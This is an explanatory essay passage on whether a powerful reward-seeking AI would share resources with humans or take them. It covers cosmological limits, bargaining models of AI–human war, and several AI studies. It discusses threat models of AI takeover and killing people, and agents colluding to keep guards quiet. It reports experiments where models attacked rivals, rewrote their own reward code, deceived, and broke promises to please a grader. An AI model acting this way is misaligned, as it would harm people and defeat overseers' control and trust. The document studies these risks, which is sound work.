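In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) argued that life in an ever-expanding universe need not end. He assumed that a mind could move into new materials that worked at lower temperatures. Halving its temperature would halve both the speed of its thoughts and the energy each thought used, so it would need a quarter as much energy per second.

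Cooling alone isn't enough, because a colder body also finds it harder to get rid of heat. At half the temperature, the mind produces a quarter as much heat but can radiate at most an eighth as much. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The mind would think for part of the time and radiate heat all the time. Suppose its temperature falls in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the age of the universe, and that the fraction of time it spends awake falls at the same rate. Then

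thoughts per unit of time ∝ t^(−0.4) × t^(−0.4) = t^(−0.8),

energy per unit of time ∝ t^(−0.4) × t^(−0.8) = t^(−1.2).

The total number of thoughts grows with time t as t^0.2, without limit, while the total energy used approaches a finite amount. The growth is extremely slow, since ten times as many thoughts take 100,000 times as long.

In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), the physicists Krauss and Starkman argued that this scheme fails. If dark energy has a constant density, the faint horizon radiation sets a minimum temperature, so the energy needed for a thought stops falling. A finite store of energy then allows only a finite number of thoughts. Ord remarks that extracting dark energy would provide a supply that grew without bound as space expanded, but Krauss and Starkman hold that nobody could turn it into useful work while its density stayed constant.

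They think the scheme would fail even without acceleration. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break. The mind also could not keep collecting energy for ever, because matter thins out as space expands and any machine's gravity attracts matter only from a limited region. A system with finite memory can perform only finitely many different computations before it has to erase something or repeat itself.

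According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that his core argument survives if analogue computers replace digital ones, but his scheme does not work if the expansion keeps accelerating. The minimum temperature is therefore the strongest objection. The argument for other universes needs more assumptions. Krauss and Starkman set aside exotic possibilities such as creating new universes, which they regard as far more speculative. They also dismiss endless repetition of the same computations because they wouldn't call it life. Repetition might be enough for a reward-maximising agent, since each reward of 1 adds to its total even if it repeats an earlier one. But the agent would still have to repair its equipment and correct errors, which involves erasing information.

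Benson-Tilsen and Soares rejected Frank Tipler's claim about abundant resources. Tipler proposed the opposite setting, a universe that stops expanding and collapses. In his Omega Point theory, computers run faster and faster during the collapse. If one step takes half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, infinitely many steps fit into one second. Energy and memory would also be effectively unlimited, even though space and time were finite. However, the theory applies only if the universe collapses, and even then the unlimited supply would come too late to relieve an earlier shortage.

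The dispute hardly matters for an agent that discounts its rewards, because Krauss and Starkman expect their limits to take effect only after more than 10⁵⁰ years, and the patient agent looks ahead about 2,700 years. It does matter without discounting. If finite energy allows only finitely many steps, the agent's total reward is finite, so it can compare plans by their totals and gains from any energy that allows another step. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward would be indifferent between plans, because that average would be 0 whatever it did.

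### What do the dark energy measurements change?

Ord's limit and the minimum temperature both depend on how dark energy behaves in the future. Cosmologists describe it by its pressure divided by its energy density, a ratio called w, which is −1 in the standard model. Ord explains that for any constant w between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would keep accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies would stay finite. If w were above −1/3, an agent could eventually reach an unlimited number of galaxies. If it stayed below −1, the expansion would ultimately tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

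In 2025, the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that w changes over time. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) recounts that the galaxy map and the microwave background together favoured changing dark energy at 3.1σ. Adding data on exploding stars gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue used. If dark energy were constant and the error estimates were right, chance would produce a discrepancy of 3.1σ about once in 500 cases, and one of 4.2σ about once in 37,000. Physicists usually require 5σ before claiming a discovery.

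The evidence has since weakened. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that better calibration of the exploding stars has reduced the significance to 3.2–3.4σ. They equate 3.2σ with odds of about five to one in favour of changing dark energy, and give the verdict "Not Proven". Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, stresses that small errors in the stars' measured brightness can bias the result, and calculates how accurate the calibration must be.

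To illustrate what changing dark energy could mean, Lahav and Shah use the formula

w = −0.75 − 0.85 × (1 − a),

where a is the size of cosmic distances relative to today. At present a is 1 and w is −0.75. By the time distances have grown by half, w is about −0.33, roughly the value at which dark energy stops accelerating the expansion. In about 6 billion years, matter dominates again, and the expansion continues at an ever slower rate. In such a universe, Ord's limit on the number of reachable galaxies would disappear. But the formula is a convenient summary of how dark energy has behaved so far, and no observation can yet test it billions of years ahead. Lahav and Shah also find that the data do not favour a future collapse, which leaves Tipler's proposal without support.

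An agent with unlimited reach might still not get unlimited resources. Ord points out that most matter may have decayed into thinly scattered particles before the agent reached it, and collecting them could take more energy than they yielded. The agent would also eventually meet other civilisations expanding from elsewhere, which would leave each with a finite share.

### The limit on the rate

Even if the total resources were infinite, the speed of light would limit how fast an agent could gain them. Suppose an agent expands in every direction at that speed through evenly spread matter. When it has reached 100 light years from its starting point, its territory grows by about 3 per cent a year. At 1,000 light years, the growth is only 0.3 per cent. If the agent's demand for energy kept growing by 3 per cent a year, it would grow faster than the agent's territory after about a century.

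The claim that an agent can obtain only a finite amount of energy in any given year is therefore well supported, because it depends on the brightness of the Sun and the speed of light, which physicists know well. Whether the total over all time is finite depends on the future of dark energy and on the dispute between Dyson and his critics. Cohen's fourth step depends only on the yearly limit, because people have to eat every year, whatever becomes available billions of years later.

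## Would a powerful agent share resources with humans or other agents?

Even an agent with a use for every joule might leave people enough to live on, partly because so much energy lies beyond the Earth. Tipler (2015) writes in *AI's Will Save Us All* that people can survive only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while machines will have the whole universe to expand into. He expects them to leave the Earth for good, much as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley and has no wish to return.

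Humans spread out from the Rift Valley, but millions of people still live and farm there. Machines that spread through the solar system could likewise keep using the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied to Tipler that richer resources elsewhere protect people only if the agent would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's resources.

Machines that the agent uses on Earth can't do other work elsewhere. A square metre of solar panel on Mercury receives about 9,000 watts, nearly 80 times Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure for an average square metre of land on Earth. An agent with few panels and a way to get them to Mercury would do better to put them all there. Once self-copying machines had filled the best sites, the Earth would be worth using too. Before the agent has rockets, the Earth's energy is all it can get. Abundance elsewhere would therefore protect people best after the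 agent has left the planet and before it runs out of better places.

### What would it cost to spare people?

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the abundance argument in a 2024 essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors but left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, it would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault would have to want to send a stranger $77; he won't do it merely because he can afford it.

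Yudkowsky therefore thinks the size of the solar system gives little reason to expect a powerful agent to share with humans. An agent that wanted people to live could keep everyone alive on 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts per person, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. An agent without that wish would leave no gap in its solar collectors for sunlight to reach the Earth.

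One reader pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so it would have been correct to predict that he would give something to the less fortunate. Another replied that Arnault chooses his own causes, and that humanity would be only one of a huge number of causes an agent could choose.

Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives another motive for killing people, unrelated to the Earth's energy. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Soares thinks the agent would find it easier to kill people than to watch them forever. He also compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people enjoy having them around.

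Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. The largest part of that gain would come from avoiding delay, since the fastest possible industrial growth would wreck the climate, and keeping the planet habitable might slow the AI down by about a month. With so little to gain, even a very weak preference about people, for or against them, would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of human societies' combined income is about $100 a year, and they spend more than that on all sorts of things they barely care about.

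Ord's estimate of how fast cosmic expansion puts galaxies out of reach supports Christiano's range, because a month's delay would lose about one in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies. But the loss also depends on how the agent values time. If an agent's reward grows with its resources and it discounts future reward by a millionth a day, a month's delay loses about 3 parts in 100,000 of the reward's value, which is 30,000 times the top of Christiano's range. Christiano lists high discount rates among the reasons an AI might kill people after all.

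Soares answered that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. He also thought an AI that cared about something like people might replace them with improved copies, as nature lovers might redesign nature to suit their taste. Carl Shulman agreed with nearly all of Christiano's reply. He noted that the AI would have enough resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every living person, so it wouldn't have to kill people to stop them from building a rival.

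In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people if it took over, and later lowered the figure. In his *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he expects a takeover to kill a large fraction of people but considers literal extinction unlikely. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

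Christiano says he knows of no plausible model of an AI's psychology that would make anyone confident it didn't care about people at all. Cohen's agent is such a model, because it values only the number its camera records. If training produces agents like that, Christiano's argument from weak preferences doesn't apply to them. If training produces a messier set of preferences, his argument is strong, because almost any mild preference for living people would outweigh a billionth of the agent's resources. The preference would still have to be for people as they are, and an AI might care about the wrong feature of them, like the agent that overwrote 0101 with 1111.

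### What could people sell?

An agent that doesn't care about people might still find them useful. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss two writers who relied on this idea. Waser (2008) argued that because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal, intelligent systems must become ethical. Hall (2007) expected powerful AI systems to behave well to benefit from trade and comparative advantage.

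**Comparative advantage** is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Country | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

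With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia exchanges 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia is faster at making both, but it gives up fewer hot dogs for each bun it makes than Sylvania does, so both save time if Freedonia concentrates on buns.

The principle guarantees a price at which both sides gain, but that price may be too low to live on. Suppose a person's daily work saves the agent half a kilowatt-hour of energy, so the agent gains by hiring the person for anything less. A human body that runs on 100 watts needs 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food a day, almost five times the most the agent would pay. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, whose work isn't always worth the hay they eat.

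The arithmetic also assumes that both countries keep their land. A thousand square metres of farmland receives roughly 2,800 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a day. Solar panels that converted a fifth of that sunlight would give the agent more than a thousand times as much energy as it saves by hiring the person in the example. If the agent can easily take the land, it gains more by doing so than by trading. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land.

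Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion from their model, in which an agent trades only while trade brings it more than force would. They find Waser's view reasonable for a machine that isn't much more powerful than all of humanity. Soares adds that an agent with advanced enough technology could turn the matter in people's bodies into a better trading partner.

People could also lose out in a market where everyone respects property rights. The economist Anton Korinek models both people and AI agents as supplying services to an economy and using up scarce resources. In his model, machines can produce goods for other machines, so the economy can keep growing without human customers. If people and machines both need something in fixed supply, such as land or energy, growing demand from machines can raise its price until people's wages no longer cover what they need.

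Suppose a worker earns 12 coins a day and needs 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food, which costs 7.20 at 3 coins per kilowatt-hour. If machines can earn 6 coins from each kilowatt-hour, they will bid the price up towards 6, where the same food costs 14.40. The worker can then no longer afford to eat, even though nobody has stolen anything. Someone who owns panels that yield 10 kilowatt-hours a day, and can turn that energy into food, could eat and sell the rest for more than 45 coins. In such an economy, people's survival depends more on what they own or are given than on their work, and owners also depend on the machines not taking their panels.

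### When is a deal better than a fight?

Taking things by force has drawbacks too. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Matthew Barnett objected that people fight very hard against anyone who intends to take them apart, and that an agent would have to account for this. He thought the essay had not shown that an agent would lose less by using force than by trading.

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be a division that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two rational sides might still fail to agree on one.

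Let the prize be worth 1. The agent would win a fight for it with probability p, and fighting would cost the agent a and people b. If each side values the prize in proportion to its share, a fight is worth p − a to the agent and 1 − p − b to people. Both sides therefore prefer to settle if people receive a share x such that

1 − p − b < x < 1 − p + a.

If the agent has a 99 per cent chance of winning a fight (p = 0.99), and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 per cent of the resources by fighting, people get between 0.9 and 1.1 per cent of the resources. People would rather fight than accept less than 0.9 per cent, and the agent would rather fight than give them more than 1.1 per cent.

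| Agent's chance of winning | Cost of fighting to each side | Least that people would accept | Most that the agent would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² | 0.99 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The last row describes an agent about as dominant as the one Christiano has in mind. If the Sun's whole output is at stake, the agent would give people less than a quarter of the sunlight that now reaches the Earth. That is still about 50,000 times the 800 gigawatts human bodies use, so a deal could keep everyone alive, although perhaps not on a planet like today's. An agent with the risk aversion that Forethought proposes would give up much more to avoid risking a fight.

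### Why might a deal fail?

Fearon's first answer was that each side may know something about its own strength that the other doesn't, and have a reason to lie about it. Suppose the agent knows it would win with probability 0.99, but people think its chance is 0.5. If fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 per cent of the resources, people will insist on at least 49.9 per cent, while the agent will give them at most 1.1 per cent. They fight, although both would have accepted a deal giving people 1 per cent if people had also known the true odds.

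People have little reason to believe an agent that claims to be strong, because a weak agent would make the same claims. Proving its strength might destroy the agent's advantage. For example, if its plan depends on an unknown flaw in the software that runs the power grid, showing people the flaw lets them repair it.

The second answer was that a side may be unable to commit to a deal. This matters most when one side is growing stronger. Suppose people would win a fight this year with probability 0.5, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, so fighting is worth 0.4 to people. Next year the agent's chance of winning will rise to 0.99 and each side's loss from fighting will fall to 0.001. The agent offers people half of everything, permanently. Both sides would prefer this to a fight now, but next year the agent could threaten war and cut people's share to about 1 per cent. People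 who foresee this do better to fight while they still have an even chance of winning.

The agent is in the same position if people are about to build a stronger successor. It may want to attack first even if they promise never to use the new system against it. Soares makes the same point about a second superintelligence. A temporary advantage can therefore be dangerous whichever side has it.

Fearon's third answer, which he thought less important, was that some things are hard to divide. Control over what is in front of the camera may be one of them.

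Cohen's agent would find it especially hard to trust a settlement, because it wants a secure reward more than energy. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 per day, has a 0.99 probability of winning a fight, and would make its reward perfectly safe by winning. With γ = 1 − 10⁻⁶ per day, the fight is worth 990,000 to it. If h is the daily chance that people break a settlement and cut off its reward for good, the settlement is worth about 1/(10⁻⁶ + h). This is more than 990,000 only if h is below about one in 100 million, which means the chance of a breach over a century would have to be less than 0.04 per cent.

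The amount of energy people keep hardly affects this calculation. Offering the agent a larger share of the power stations would do little to win its agreement if it thought people might still pull off the paper. Keeping the agent weaker would help much more, because it would tolerate a risk of about 3.6 per cent a century if its chance of winning were only 0.5.

The two sides might make promises more credible by giving up weapons step by step. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a process in which players take turns permanently giving up some of their options, each checking that the other has done so before taking its own next step. The players have to arrange the steps so that neither gains by stopping halfway. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this isn't always possible, and that it can be very hard to compute whether it is.

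### Would legal rights for AI keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a solution in private law. They expect human-level systems that make and carry out long-term plans to have goals that people don't want. They use game theory to argue that today's law would probably put humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best to disempower or destroy the other permanently, whatever the other does. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms, so that the two sides could make many small trades that benefit both.

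A commentary for the Institute for Law & AI points out that corporations and states already have such rights, and that the rights reduce conflict among them. *Beyond Control*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the proposal with a peace in which people simply promise to give the AIs something valuable. People might break such a promise under pressure and attack first, and a small shift in the balance of power could end the peace. A trade is easier to sustain because each side gains from it.

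The prisoner's dilemma that Conitzer and Oesterheld use shows how repetition helps. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. In a single round, defecting is always better. If the players meet again and again, each can threaten to stop cooperating for ever after the first betrayal. Cooperation then brings a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ), while betrayal brings 4 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

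3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ),

which holds for any γ of at least 1/3.

This threat works only if the victim survives to carry it out. Conitzer and Oesterheld remark that a nuclear war is fought only once. Suppose that betrayal destroys the other side, and that the winner gets 4 in the first round and s in every later one. If s is 2, because the winner misses the trade, peace is still the better choice for any γ above 1/2. If s is 3 or more, because the winner does at least as well with the other side's land and no trade as it did in peace, betrayal is better however patient the agent is. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore depends on people having something to offer that the agent can't get by replacing them.

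Rights could also make the commitment problem worse. An AI that can own property and sign contracts can buy factories, computers and influence, and so grow stronger with each profitable trade. If people expect it to become able to ignore the courts, they may prefer to attack before then. Limits on what AIs may own could slow this growth in power, but would also reduce what AIs gain from peace.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised another difficulty by asking whether people could run a society that respected dogs' property rights. Nobody could tell whether a dog had understood a sale, and clever traders would soon own all the dogs' property. If an AI is as much better at bargaining than people as people are than dogs, it could acquire people's resources through legal contracts, without violence. The reader suggested something like a basic income, so that people's mistakes wouldn't ruin them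 permanently.

These objections are much weaker for systems of roughly human ability, the kind Salib and Goldstein write about. Such systems could lose a war, would probably need human labour and infrastructure, and could hardly outwit everyone they did business with. The proposal might give people time to prepare for stronger systems. It would help less against the agent in Cohen's argument, which can already beat people.

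### What if there are several powerful agents?

Cohen sees no reason why reward-maximising agents would refuse to collude with a more advanced one, though some people hope that other AI systems would restrain it. On the podcast Hear This Idea, he considered a group of somewhat superhuman agents that people set to guard a much more advanced agent. If the guards also maximise reward, the advanced agent can offer to create a helper that takes over the world and gives all of them maximal reward for ever, as long as the guards keep quiet.

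He then considered two agents of similar strength, neither able to overpower the other. He expects them to cooperate to secure both their rewards and to "leave us out of the loop". Most of the energy they used would benefit both. For example, a system that deflects comets protects two cameras as well as it protects one. Neither agent would have to give up much for the other, but either could lose everything in a fight.

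Cohen assumes here that the agents' goals are compatible. Each wants its own camera to show a 1, and both cameras can do so at once. An interviewer suggested giving the second agent the goal of thwarting the first, which would turn their contest into a constant-sum game. Cohen replied that such a balance would be very unstable. He compared it to two players who throw basketballs from opposite sides of a hoop and hope that the balls collide in the air every time, because if either player ever slips, the other scores.

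He also assumes that the agents can trust each other. Software has some advantages here. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe programs that read each other's code before they choose. One cooperates 1 per cent of the time without looking at its opponent's code, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. Two copies of this program always end up cooperating, and neither side could gain by submitting a different program. People can't let others inspect their brains in this way, so agents might be able to make binding agreements that people could not join.

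Compatible goals don't guarantee cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two agents provide a service together, and each chooses the quality of its part from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the worse part. Both agents want it to be good, but each also gets a small bonus for choosing the lower quality. If both choose 7, each gets a payoff of 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so the other has a reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only stable outcome is that both choose 0 and get 2. Two agents that share a comet defence might undermine it in the same way if each saved energy by doing slightly less than the other. Reading each other's code could prevent this, but Cohen's claim that cooperation would be easy depends on some such mechanism.

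Christiano considers war between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI gives up much more by sparing people when it has competitors. Suppose two equally strong agents double their resources every month, and each will end up with a share of the reachable universe in proportion to its strength. If one of them waits a month to keep the Earth habitable, its share falls from a half to a third. It loses a sixth of the reachable universe, whereas a lone agent would lose perhaps a billionth by waiting. If each agent could verify that the other was waiting too, each would lose only as much as a lone agent would.

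What the other agents want also affects whether such an agreement leaves people out. If one of two equally strong agents values human survival even slightly, it can ask for control of the Earth as part of the settlement. The other agent would give up about a billionth of the resources to avoid a fight in which it might lose half of them or more. Cohen's prediction therefore requires that no agent with the power to bargain has any use or liking for people.

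## What do experiments and incidents show?

Researchers can run small experiments on how agents treat one another when a resource is scarce. They can also test whether trained systems pursue the score itself or the task it measures, and study cases where AI agents gained access nobody had given them.

### Apples and beams

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) describes a game in which two agents collect apples on a small grid. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. The apple reappears after a fixed number of steps, which the researchers could change to make apples scarce or plentiful. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a set time. Hitting the rival brings no reward, so the only reason for an agent to do it is to have the apples to itself.

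Leibo and colleagues trained small neural networks by trial and error, over 40 million steps, to play a game in which two agents collect apples and can fire at each other. A hit removes the rival for a time. They measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both were in the game. The agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and fired less where apples were plentiful or the rival soon came back.

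Agents with a higher discount factor also attacked more readily, probably because the benefit of an attack comes only later, when the attacker can pick apples undisturbed. But when apples were very abundant, even these far-sighted agents didn't learn to attack. The apples came back faster than one agent could pick them, so an agent gained nothing by removing its rival.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple per step, and two agents get equal shares of whatever grows. An agent can attack by spending one step picking nothing, which then removes its rival for a while. The model leaves out discounting and retaliation.

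| Apples grown per step | Each agent's share | One agent alone | Attack pays if the rival is gone for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | More than 1 step |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | More than 1 step |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | More than 3 steps |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 1 | More than 9 steps |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Never |

Peace in the last row depends as much on the limit of one apple per step as on the number of apples. If an agent could use apples to build more pickers, neither two apples per step nor any other fixed number would be enough for it. The experiment therefore supports Cohen's contrast between finite and unlimited resources for agents that can use only a limited amount. It does not show whether an agent guarding its reward has such a limit.

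Larger networks were more aggressive in the apple game. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to hitting a moving rival being harder to learn than picking apples, which gives larger networks an advantage in learning it. In their second game, where two wolves earn more by catching their prey together, larger networks cooperated more, so the apple result doesn't show that more capable agents are generally more dangerous. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience fired less in the apple game, apparently because the extra experience helped them more with dodging than with aiming.

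Perolat and colleagues (2017) studied a companion game with a shared stock of apples. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes the apples as regrowing at a rate proportional to the number of apples nearby. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group gains by leaving enough apples for the stock to recover. Scarcity is then partly the agents' own doing, because picking too quickly can exhaust a stock that could have fed everyone indefinitely, even if no agent fires a beam.

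### Language models and short supplies

Language models start an experiment with habits from human text and later training, rather than learning to compete over millions of rounds, and researchers describe the situation to them in words. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed such models in a simulated world where moving uses 2 units of energy, standing still uses 1, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The researchers gave the agents these rules but didn't tell them to survive.

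In the harshest test, two agents were side by side with 20 units of energy each, and there was no other energy available. An attack could only postpone the attacker's death. The researchers ran the test with eight models, then repeated it with one added sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, with the game sentence | Shared | Shared, with the game sentence |
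|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages appear to come from only six trials per condition, since all of them are multiples of one sixth and the averages and standard deviations that Masumori and Ikegami give for sharing fit that number. If so, GPT-4o would have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text contradicts its table about which version of the prompt stopped the attacks.

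Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct that models absorb from human writing, and they think larger models are more aggressive. The table gives little support to the second claim, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. The researchers did not run the same two-agent test with plenty of energy, so it is unclear how many of the attacks were due to scarcity. In a longer simulation with energy sources, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked sometimes. GPT-4.1-mini agents in energy-rich areas stayed there once they had enough energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

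In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the north. Every model except GPT-4o-mini always complied when the path was safe. When the path led through poison, compliance fell to 33 per cent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied. The agents that held back may have valued survival above the task, but an agent that cared only about the treasure might also have hesitated. The instructions warned that anyone who stepped on the poison would die soon, and a dead agent can't collect treasure.

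Later experiments gave conflicting results on the effects of scarcity. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents live in a shared world where they can leave objects and texts for others to find. They were more aggressive (0.093 on the paper's measure) and more territorial when food was abundant than at other food levels, and moderate scarcity encouraged them to coordinate. Aggression was even higher, at 0.12, when agents could not see what others had left behind. Being able to build on one another's work seems to have mattered at least as much as the amount of food.

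*The Energy Society* (2026) cut the number of paid jobs per round from 12 to 6, in a setting where agents need the pay to stay active. With fewer jobs, the larger models were active for fewer rounds on average, but the three small models stayed active throughout. The agents also spent less energy per round, perhaps because a shorter list made good jobs easier to spot. The experiment measured how well agents coped, but the paper doesn't report whether they acted against one another.

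Scarcity could also lead to dishonesty rather than violence. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that, in simulated trade, the odds that a message was misaligned, for instance because it misstated something, were 1.58 times as high when the sender's stock was in its lowest quarter (95 per cent confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). If 10 per cent of messages were misaligned at other times, this would mean about 15 per cent when stock was low. When other language models judged the messages, the ratio fell to between 1.31 and 1.36, and the confidence intervals included 1, which would mean no effect. The result involves an instrumental goal only if agents short of stock lied to get more. They may instead have been too busy to check their facts.

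How a situation is framed can affect agents' behaviour as much as the supply of resources does. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested agents in two games, one in which they shared a network's capacity and one in which they competed as firms choosing how much to produce. When prompts covered several rounds and described a situation in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss, the agents tended to cooperate, even where each could have gained by acting selfishly. This result depends on the prompt and the model. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied agents that could neither attack nor negotiate. Seven small language models repeatedly chose whether to try for a resource with room for between one and six of them, without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there were. Agents in this position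 can crowd one another out without any hostility.

Reinforcement learners that train inside a game can learn that scarcity makes aggression rewarding, as Leibo and colleagues observed. The language models mostly had no chance to learn this from experience. Their behaviour shows how they already tend to respond when a shortage is described to them. This tendency varies between models, and a single sentence may have changed it for GPT-4o. Their behaviour is weak evidence about an agent that calculates how much it will lose from a shortage.

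### Exploiting a test or wanting the score

**Reward hacking** occurs when a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, for instance by marking difficult tests to be skipped. Turner pointed out that such a model does not necessarily have the reward signal itself as its goal. A model that did, like Cohen's agent, would switch to another trick if that produced more reward.

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether reward hacking can lead to tampering with the reward itself. They trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of gaming, beginning with flattery. Some of these models later rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, although nobody had trained them to do that and it happened in only a small fraction of trials. Rewriting the code is closer to the covered camera than ordinary cheating is, but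 it could also be a learned pattern of gaming applied to a new file.

In a November 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in some of the environments Anthropic uses to train its own models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive and sabotage in situations unrelated to the tests. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

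The model learned different things under the two descriptions, even though the same actions earned the same rewards. As with the box and the camera, the rewards alone did not determine what the model came to pursue. The result also makes the wider misbehaviour hard to explain as a simple desire for reward, since the model had as much reason to want reward in either case.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran a more direct test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a model believed about its **grader**, the automated process that scores its output, and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the preferences of the grader and of a second authority. They then trained one copy of the model on documents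 in which, for example, the grader liked double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership liked single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If the first copy uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

The second authority is essential because, in early trials without it, models that learned one authority's preferences tended to assume that the others shared them. A model trying to please users might therefore have followed the grader's preferences because it assumed users had the same ones.

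The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, which still sided slightly with the grader. The researchers think this model had learned its role less thoroughly than the others.

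They then applied the method to four copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of reinforcement learning and without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later copies sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The copies' behaviour changed much less in conflicts between users, leadership and European law, which didn't involve the grader.

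The same approach worked for honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can complete its work only by breaking the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

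Before it learned anything from the documents, the late copy broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time. Telling it that the grader wanted the task completed changed little, but telling it that the grader wanted honesty nearly stopped the lying. In both cases, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. A second test, in which a model is under pressure to falsify reports, gave similar results.

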